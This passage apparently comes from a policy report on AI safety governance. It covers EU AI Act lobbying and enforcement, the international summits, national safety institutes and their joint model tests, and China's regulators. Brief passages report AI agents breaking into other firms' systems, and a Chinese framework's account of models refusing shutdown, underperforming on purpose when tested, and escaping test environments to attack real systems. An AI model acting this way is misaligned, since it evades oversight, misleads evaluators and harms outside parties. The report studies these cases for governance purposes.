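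Mistral's connections were even closer. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the company in April 2023, and its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months later. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As minister, he had called for more regulation, even if Europe's rules then differed from America's. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies opposed the draft Act. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, he was in charge of EU relations at the Brussels office Mistral opened that summer. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI company, wrote after dining with Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée that he had never before said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next.

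Meetings alone don't prove influence. Macron had courted technology founders for years, and Germany's digital minister came from a liberal party that disliked regulation in general, so both governments may already have agreed with the companies. O's change of mind, Polu's remark and the match between Aleph Alpha's request and the German position are better evidence of influence than the number of meetings. Italy doesn't fit the industry explanation well, because it signed the paper without having a developer of comparable standing.

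It is also hard to say whose interests a national champion represents. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. A simpler reading is that both companies wanted a softer Act, and that a French start-up was a more persuasive advocate in Paris than a large American company would have been.

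### The duties that survived

Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the models out of the law. After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, the two sides agreed on two levels of duty. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some relief for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

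The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The Commission can add models below that threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but officials can calculate it before anybody has tested the model.

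The threshold also settled the political dispute. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, only GPT-4 exceeded it at the time, so the strictest duties survived without applying to any European company, much as the industry explanation would predict. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis was satisfied too. However, outside estimates put Mistral's larger models above the threshold from 2024.

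The Act left the details of these duties to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The version published in July 2025 covers four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large technology companies had "structural advantages" during the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Even so, Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed.

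A week before Mistral agreed to the code, it joined Airbus, Lufthansa and dozens of other European companies in signing an open letter that asked for a two-year pause in the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, quoted the signatories' complaint that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules threatened competitiveness.

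The Commission at first rejected the pause, then agreed to the part that mattered to most European companies, a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The duties on frontier developers kept their original dates, and the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

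The delay to the high-risk rules fits the industry explanation better than any other episode since 2023. Those rules fall on banks, employers, hospitals and machine makers, which every member state has, whereas the strictest duties on models fall mostly on a few American companies. The delay also had a practical reason, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. But ministers would probably have been less sympathetic to that problem if all the companies waiting for the standards had been American.

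### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August and that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

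In October the Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after agents from both companies broke into other firms' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered this. By late November the Commission had asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which favours strict enforcement.

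The Commission was still gathering information at that point. Campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the toughest obligations depend on the companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check. National enforcement is further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, though the deadline was the previous August (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

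### The Paris summit

Macron hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French government called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. Safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes alongside work, innovation and culture, AI in the public interest, and international governance. Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

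About 60 countries and organisations signed the closing statement, including France, China, India, Japan, Canada and the EU. It called for inclusive, sustainable and safe AI, but contained little on severe risks and no new commitments from developers. Britain declined to sign because, its government said, the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which ministers denied. The United States also refused, as part of a wider turn against international AI rules that Vice-President JD Vance announced in his speech at the summit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity, saying governments had not kept pace with the technology.

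France had reasons unrelated to Mistral for moving the summit's agenda away from catastrophic risk. Many countries outside the Bletchley group cared more about access to AI, and a broader agenda brought them in. But as host, Macron chose what leaders would announce at the summit, and he chose investment. His priorities were much the same at the end of 2026, when the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) appeared on the same day as a European public-private initiative for research on "sovereign" AI. By then, Mistral had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

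Ten days before the summit, France had also created its own safety institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). It has no separate legal existence and coordinates four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a team of government specialists who analyse digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business. This arrangement suits a government that wants to test models for threats to national security without giving a new regulator power over French developers. It also spared the government the cost of recruiting a large technical staff, as Britain had done.

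### Germany under Merz

Olaf Scholz's party lost the election of February 2025, and the conservative Friedrich Merz became chancellor in May. His government created a ministry for digital affairs and gave it responsibility for the AI Act, which the economy and justice ministries had shared. This changed the organisation of German AI policy more than its direction. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission published its Omnibus, the German and French governments called for a one-year delay to the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems.

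In November 2026 Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*. He was referring to dependence on foreign suppliers. He wants Germany to develop and run its own technology, from hardware to software, although Amazon and Nvidia were among the companies that pledged €225 billion of investment at a summit in October.

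By then, Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to build the largest models and turned to helping companies and public bodies use AI. If Germany's position in 2023 had depended on that one start-up, its opposition should have softened. Instead, it grew stronger and shifted from duties on foundation models to the high-risk rules, which affect the country's manufacturers. The industry explanation therefore fits Germany better if "domestic companies" includes those that put AI into cars and machines as well as those that train it.

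### Leading laboratories and requests for oversight

Britain and the United States are the obvious counterexamples to the industry explanation. Both host leading laboratories, yet both founded testing bodies in November 2023, before France or Germany had done anything comparable. The explanation may still hold, because neither country imposed much on its companies. British testing depended on the companies' consent, and Congress passed no law on frontier models, whereas the EU, which had a much smaller AI industry at stake, legislated.

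The influence of domestic AI companies explains most of the record, but not all of it. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. California, where most of the leading companies are based, passed a law on frontier developers in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill that much of the industry opposed. Governments can evidently place some burdens on their own leading companies. The industry explanation predicts the form of a government's commitment better than it predicts whether the government makes one.

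Some laboratories also asked for oversight. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that powerful models should require a licence. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Companies often support regulation in general but object to specific rules, so a public request for oversight is weak evidence of what they will accept.

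By September 2026 the requests were harder to dismiss. Amodei had said that companies must slow the advance of their models, and the EU was demanding that developers prove theirs safe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. On 16 September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe should help to "pace the frontier". The plan, set out in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), was to bring the main laboratories together and support efforts the industry had already begun. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale", according to Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (2026). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found her praise for guardrails ironic, given the Omnibus.

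If Crider is right, company influence can put safety on the agenda as well as keep it off, so the industry explanation can't predict anything until we know what the companies want. Von der Leyen had her own reason to be receptive. In the same speech she said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to gain the most from it, and a competitor that has stopped trying to win a race loses less from limits on it. Macron and Merz were still trying to compete, and in June France and Germany had jointly called for European AI sovereignty, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026).

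### Britain's dependence on foreign laboratories

British safety policy can be read as industrial policy. Davies's *A Lost Decade?*, a history of Britain's industrial approach to AI for the AI Now Institute, treats the "pivot to 'AI safety'" in 2023 as the latest of four phases in that approach. By his account, Britain advertised itself as third in the world while depending heavily on DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory. Excluding DeepMind cuts Britain's share of citations in the 100 leading AI papers from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent. Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity. In 2018 Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the Taskforce, asked whether the government should buy DeepMind back from Google.

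Britain could not do that in 2023. Testing models was a cheaper role, and it made London more attractive to the laboratories. OpenAI announced its first foreign office there in June 2023, the month Sunak announced the summit. On this reading, the government gave way over the model weights because it needed the goodwill of foreign companies. The same need would explain why AISI never became the regulator that Blair and Hague had proposed.

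Several other policies would have served the same strategy, which weakens this reading. Britain could have offered tax relief, cheap electricity or a lighter version of the EU's rules, and France attracted investment without focusing on catastrophic risk. Britain's industrial position explains why ministers preferred voluntary testing to a licensing law, but the advisers' influence is still needed to explain why the tests looked for biological weapons and loss of control.

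## Summits, safety institutes and governments copying one another

In 2023 Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia had no AI laboratory comparable to DeepMind or OpenAI, and none of their leaders had a circle of advisers like Sunak's. All five have since set up a safety institute. According to the imitation explanation, they did so because other governments had, and because a series of summits gave them an invitation, a deadline and a template.

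The dates are the best evidence that international meetings prompted governments to set up safety institutes. South Korea announced its institute at the AI summit it hosted in Seoul in May 2024, and Singapore named its own during the same two days. Canada opened its institute nine days before the institutes first met as a group, in San Francisco that November, and South Korea opened its own six days after the meeting. France created INESIA ten days before the Paris summit. Australia announced its institute about a week before the group met in San Diego in December 2025. No change in the technology explains why so many governments acted in those weeks.

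The early institutes were also alike. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that the researchers Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest called them the first institutional model of AI governance that different governments had adopted in a similar form. The British, American and Japanese institutes were all government bodies that employed technical staff, concentrated on the safety of advanced models and had almost no power to regulate, although the three countries were taking quite different approaches to AI law.

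Summits encourage this copying because the host needs an achievement to announce and each guest needs something to say. An institute suits both, since ministers can announce one before it has any staff. By the end of the Bletchley summit, South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two, which created a series of deadlines. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that South Korea had announced its institute at its own summit and suggested that France might do the same in Paris. France announced its institute ten days before the Paris summit.

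### Four routes from one government to another

Each of the four routes of policy diffusion should leave different evidence. A government that learns copies a policy because it has seen the policy work, so its officials should have waited for results, studied them, and changed the design to avoid other countries' mistakes. Competition leads a government to copy so that it doesn't lose companies, investment or standing to a rival, and the signs are matching offers and a hurry to be first. Pressure comes from a stronger state or an international body, and there should be evidence of an obligation, a condition attached to money, or a threat. Imitation means copying governments regarded as peers, whatever the results, and the signs are a borrowed name and list of functions, timing close to gatherings of those peers, and few resources.

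In 2024 the five governments had little evidence on whether institutes reduce risk. AISI was six months old at the time of the Seoul summit. Later that year, CFG found that the institutes' public work amounted to evaluations by AISI, the drafting of codes of practice and some broad international coordination. Governments did learn methods from one another. Japan modelled its AI guidelines partly on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Iyer. *AI Safety Institutes* reports that Britain and the United States agreed to exchange staff, and that Britain and Canada agreed to share computing resources for safety research.

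Competition also played some part. CFG thought governments had set up institutes partly because each wanted to shape international rules according to its own vision. But being early did not decide which institute had the most influence, since some laboratories told CFG they worked with AISI because its work was the best.

There is almost no evidence that pressure worked. Germany and Italy signed the same founding statement in Seoul as the other members but had announced no institute by the autumn. The only visible consequence was that the American list of founding members in September 2024 included Kenya instead of them. Their inaction also counts against imitation as an explanation, because they had the same invitation, deadline and template as the other members. Germany could leave the work to the EU's AI Office, but France had the same option, so that alone does not explain why the two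 countries differed.

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities and found evidence of all four routes. Imitation faded sooner than the others, and small cities were more prone to it than large ones. If the same holds for states, a burst of new institutes should have followed Bletchley and then stopped. This is roughly what happened, as Australia's is the only known new body since February 2025 among the fourteen governments compared earlier.

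### The Seoul summit and the network

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. The leaders listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as aims of the summit series, which made it easier for countries with little interest in catastrophic risk to take part.

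At the summit, sixteen developers, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, also promised that before the Paris summit they would publish plans for recognising and handling severe risks from their models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last weeks before Paris. Governments also undertook to agree on the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. They did not confirm these thresholds in Paris, although CFG reported that they were due to do so.

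Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. At the summit, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, launched a network of institutes based on the statement. According to CSIS, the text mentioned accelerating the science of AI safety but defined no specific goals, and it listed joint research and shared evaluations only as things that cooperation "may include". CSIS noted that most companies affected by any common standards would be American, so Washington had its own reasons to lead.

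The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement of 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

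The statement described the members as institutes "and government mandated offices". Australia had no institute, and the EU's member was a regulator. Governments therefore did not need to found an institute to join, and those that did so anyway were responding to a weaker pressure, such as the awkwardness of being the member without one.

### Five institutes

| | Announced | Opened | Nearest gathering | Parent body | Money |
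|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Seven weeks after Bletchley | Information-technology Promotion Agency, an affiliate of the economy and trade ministry | Unclear |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Centre dates from 2022 | During the Seoul summit | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50m set-up grant, 2022 |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Six weeks before Seoul; opened nine days before San Francisco | Innovation ministry | C$50m over five years |
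| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | At the Seoul summit; opened six days after San Francisco | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unclear |
| Australia | November 2025 | Planned for early 2026 | About a week before San Diego | Industry department | A$29.9m |

Governments often save announcements for an occasion, so the timing of an announcement is weaker evidence of a summit's influence than it seems. Singapore had funded its centre two years before the Seoul summit, and Canada had committed its money before the summit began. In both cases the summits determined the date or the name, but the decision had other causes.

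Japan's institute came closest to having a champion at the top of government. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida used Japan's 2023 chairmanship of the G7 group of rich democracies to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. After that, having no technical body would have embarrassed Japan. Kishida announced the institute that December, and it opened with a small staff, many of them on loan from ministries and other agencies. Its mandate covers evaluation methods, possible standards and international coordination.

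In Singapore, officials who already worked on the subject took the initiative. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital sector, had published an AI governance framework in 2019 and a testing toolkit in 2022. The government gave the Digital Trust Centre a new title and a wider task. CFG contrasted this with the EU's AI Office, which also grew out of earlier arrangements. By the autumn of 2024, Singapore had tried to break the safeguards of a frontier model, while the AI Office was still looking for senior staff.

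Justin Trudeau announced Canada's institute in April 2024 as part of a C$2.4 billion package, most of it for computing power and about 2 per cent of it for the institute. François-Philippe Champagne's innovation ministry ran the institute, and much of the research went to the National Research Council and, through CIFAR, to academics. CIFAR is a research organisation that had funded Hinton and Bengio long before deep learning was popular. Canada is the weakest of the five cases for imitation because it had a respected group of scientists worried about AI and might have created an institute without any summit.

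South Korea is the strongest example of a summit leading a government to create an institute. Yoon's government needed a result for its own summit, and the science ministry placed the institute inside a large state electronics and telecommunications laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security, presented it as a partner that would help Korean companies compete abroad, not as a regulator.

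Australia joined the network in 2024, and the ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton announced an institute 18 months later, in November 2025. In the meantime, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources took part in the network's tests with researchers from Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO. The department describes this work in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A week after the announcement, the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws, although it had proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI the year before. Companies had less reason to oppose the institute than the rest of the safety agenda.

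### How the parent body shaped the work

In all five countries, the ministry or agency responsible for the growth of the technology sector took charge of the institute. These bodies usually deal with companies that make or buy software, and to those companies a safe model is chiefly a reliable one that customers will trust. AISI, by contrast, had the intelligence agencies' help from the start.

Being part of a standards agency shaped the American institute. NIST has no power to regulate; it takes measurements and publishes voluntary guidance. Its new institute gathered a consortium of more than 200 organisations, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the first members. CSIS lists nine subjects that the institute gave the consortium to work on. They include ways of finding dangerous capabilities in a model, but also authenticating digital content and defining the skills that AI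 workers need. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". CSIS compared the institute's possible future role to that of the American road safety agency, whose crash-test ratings carmakers use in their advertising.

Japan's AI safety institute sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which runs national examinations for IT professionals and advises companies on cybersecurity. The institute soon produced guides for companies on how to evaluate an AI system and how to attack their own system to find its weaknesses. Singapore's centre worked on safe design and on tracing where AI-generated content came from, and CFG noted that it had to balance safety against the spread of AI. The Korean and Canadian institutes, which depend on research organisations, work largely through studies and methods.

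The choice of parent body may reflect a government's view of safety as much as it shaped the institute's, since a government that valued safety as an aid to adoption would naturally have given the job to its industry ministry. Institutes with ordinary parent bodies could still address severe risks. The Japanese and American institutes had both committed to evaluating advanced models, and according to CFG both had expressed concern about chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. But they had to add that work to the parent body's normal business, alongside colleagues who mostly did other work.

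### From Bletchley to Geneva

Bletchley was the only one of these summits with "safety" in its title. The AI Seoul Summit came next, followed by the AI Action Summit in Paris, which emphasised investment, and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, which focused on access and development. Each host chose a subject that suited its own position, and each gave more countries a reason to attend.

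Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government expects to spend nearly six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will lead the preparations. Competition was one reason for hosting, since the government wanted to present the country as a research and innovation hub, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). The same page mentions human rights as one focus.

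Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, argued in the column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that this was a critical moment in history and that the Geneva summit must produce more than a pleasant group photograph. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits, which is difficult because their aims were so different. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The agreement Burnham wants is meant for the G20, outside this series of summits.

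This drift fits the imitation explanation well. A change in the summits' theme should have made little difference to governments that founded institutes because they were worried about severe risks, but governments that wanted something to announce would have switched to announcing other things. Since Paris, the usual announcements have been data centres, investment and training schemes.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name. At its San Diego meeting in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke about trust as the foundation of progress. The trade news service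 MLex was blunter in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States had removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year, so keeping it would have been awkward for the two most influential members.

The network's members still cooperate on technical questions. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed after the San Diego meeting that evaluators should state in advance what they are testing for, make their tests repeatable, check their results for errors and consider different languages. They left open whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. That is a large omission for bodies concerned with severe harm, because a minister can learn little from a score for hacking skill without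 some account of who could use the skill and against what.

In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, intended for independent evaluators. They also published short papers on questions left over from San Diego, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test would inform. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help an attacker, such as weapons-related test data. The Seoul meeting, like those in San Diego and in Vancouver in 2025, took place alongside a large machine-learning conference. The network now schedules many of its meetings around researchers' calendars, which probably makes it sturdier but also keeps it further from heads of government.

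### Which institutes run the tests

The network's three published joint tests give a rough measure of which members can evaluate a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each of the ten members did, based on the test reports. It separates designing a test from running it, because a member can write questions or check translations without access to the model.

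In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. On a set of questions in 14 languages, it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The exercise published in February 2025 had a cybersecurity part, which Britain led, and a larger part on whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu among the languages tested. Singapore gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts, an AI system scored the answers, and people checked the scores. The AI scorer disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9 per cent in Japanese.

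The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. UK AISI reported that in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents passed about 60 to 70 per cent of the tests, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise on conversation. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and topics and the data were limited. Automatic scorers disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that tested only in English would have missed most of these disagreements.

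Adan and colleagues found that Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises, Australia in two, and the United States, Japan, South Korea, France and the EU's AI Office in one each. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs, but they translated, checked answers, wrote the analysis for their own languages and helped interpret the cybersecurity results.

Having an institute evidently had little to do with which states ran models in the 2025 exercises. Australia ran models in both before it had announced an institute, while Canada, with a funded institute, ran none. Australia's department could call on Data61, an established group of researchers. The number of institutes is therefore a poor guide to which states can check a developer's claims.

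The record has gaps. The pilot report names only its three leaders, and Canada may have specialised in languages by agreement. The exercises also leave out the institutes' work at home, which is the most important work the British and American bodies do. In the first two exercises, the network practised its methods on models that anyone could already download. None of the three exercises centred on biological weapons or loss of control. A much smaller group matters for unreleased frontier models, and for Anthropic's Mythos the only member from outside the United States was AISI.

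### Whether a shallow start can build expertise

Supporters of the institutes can reply that a government's motives for opening one matter less than what its staff learn. A government that opens an institute for publicity may still end up with twenty engineers who know how to test a model. Governments without such people can't tell whether a developer's assurances are sound, as Britain discovered in 2023.

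The joint tests support this to some extent. Between the February and July exercises of 2025, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office went from contributing comments, translations or test material to running models themselves. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya, which had only checked and analysed Kiswahili answers in February, wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for July. Only one other member outside the leadership contributed new tasks. South Korea's institute has since gone further and tested, with Singapore's, whether agents leak data during routine work, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*.

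Other members did less over time. Japan helped lead the February exercise and ran its own tests, but in July it only translated, checked and analysed. The United States led part of the pilot, contributed comments in February and was absent in July. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise after the third, so the network's most practical form of training seems to have stopped after eight months.

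Kenya's case also shows that practice in testing does not necessarily make a country independent. Singapore ran and scored Kenya's tasks with its own platform and instruments, although Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automatic scoring was least reliable. Kenya has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but Adan and colleagues found that it had no computing capacity of its own. They conclude that members should get direct access to the models and each lead part of a test, because more help on the present terms would leave them just as dependent.

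Testing expertise has brought authority over developers only where a legislature granted it. In February 2025 the AI Office's only recorded contribution to the joint tests was comments. Eighteen months later it could demand information from OpenAI and fine the company, because the AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had begun to apply. Singapore has run models in every exercise and is the most accomplished tester among the smaller members, but it still needs a company's consent to examine a model before release.

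## China and the weight of the state's own security and control bodies

Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it with the state and test it first. Britain and Singapore, by contrast, depend on a company's consent to examine its model. China's formal requirement goes further than anything AISI can demand, but in practice the tests have mostly checked whether the chatbot produces text that the Communist Party would find politically unacceptable.

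The state-apparatus explanation starts from the bodies a government already has for security, technical standards and control of information. These bodies have staff, budgets and legal powers, and a new danger gives them a reason to ask for more of each, so nobody has to persuade a leader to create a new body. If this explanation is right, we would expect officials to deal first with the AI risks most like those they already police, and to address unfamiliar ones, such as loss of control, later and through existing procedures.

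China is the best test of whether AI safety can become a national priority without public political pressure. No opposition party there can accuse the government of neglecting AI, and campaigners cannot press ministers in public as they did in London. Yet the country's Five-Year Plan now includes AI safety, and Xi Jinping, the Party leader and president, raises it with foreign leaders.

### From recommendation feeds to loss of control

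In 2021 China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users of a news or video app see next. Rules on deepfakes followed in 2022 and required conspicuous labels. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces both to what officials call content security, the worry that AI could undermine the Party's control of information.

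The generative AI measures of July 2023 had the same purpose. Under a technical standard of early 2024, a company had to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones, so a company could not pass by making the model refuse everything. The July measures were still milder than their draft. The leadership wanted growth after the Covid lockdowns, and the final text gave development and safety equal weight.

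China signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, a few weeks after publishing its own Global AI Governance Initiative. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to the summit. It sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit in 2025. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, suggests that the higher rank may reflect the change in the summit's emphasis. He adds that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France invited them early and at leader level.

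In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which it listed with pandemics and cybersecurity as a matter of public safety. The official explainer referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province was more specific in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology".

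In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials. His remarks covered monitoring AI, giving early warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Chinese officials already plan for epidemics and industrial accidents in much the same terms. That September the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI incidents. But the legislature's revision of the Cybersecurity Law in the same period put no new duties on developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

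Xi's phrases reappeared in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan, most of them about using the technology in the economy. The plan calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life and for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, but the only specific dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. Concordia promotes work on severe risks, so its finding that the plan barely mentions them carries some weight.

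The fullest treatment of catastrophic risk is in a less authoritative text, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 and has revised each September since. Version 2.0 gave considerable space to extreme risks such as loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should be alert to whether it will develop beyond their ability to predict and control it. The preface describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately performed badly after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The last description closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier. The framework is not binding, and its principles still make promoting AI innovation the first priority.

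### Which body does what

| Body | Usual work | Part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates the internet and data, including political content | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs registration and testing before release |
| TC260 | Writes cybersecurity standards, under the CAC | Drafts the Framework and the standards for testing models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy | Coordinates AI policy between ministries; leads the programme to spread AI through industry |
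| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes and oversees industry and telecoms | Co-signs the CAC's rules; its research academy, CAICT, tests and certifies models |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and plans strategy | Published ethical norms in 2021; advises leaders on where AI is heading |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy | Coordinates its AI work through the arms control department |
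| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | None before February 2025 | Represents Chinese institutions abroad; tests no models itself |

This account of the division of labour comes mostly from Sheehan, who warns that outsiders find the rivalries between these bodies hard to understand. Only the last body in the table is new.

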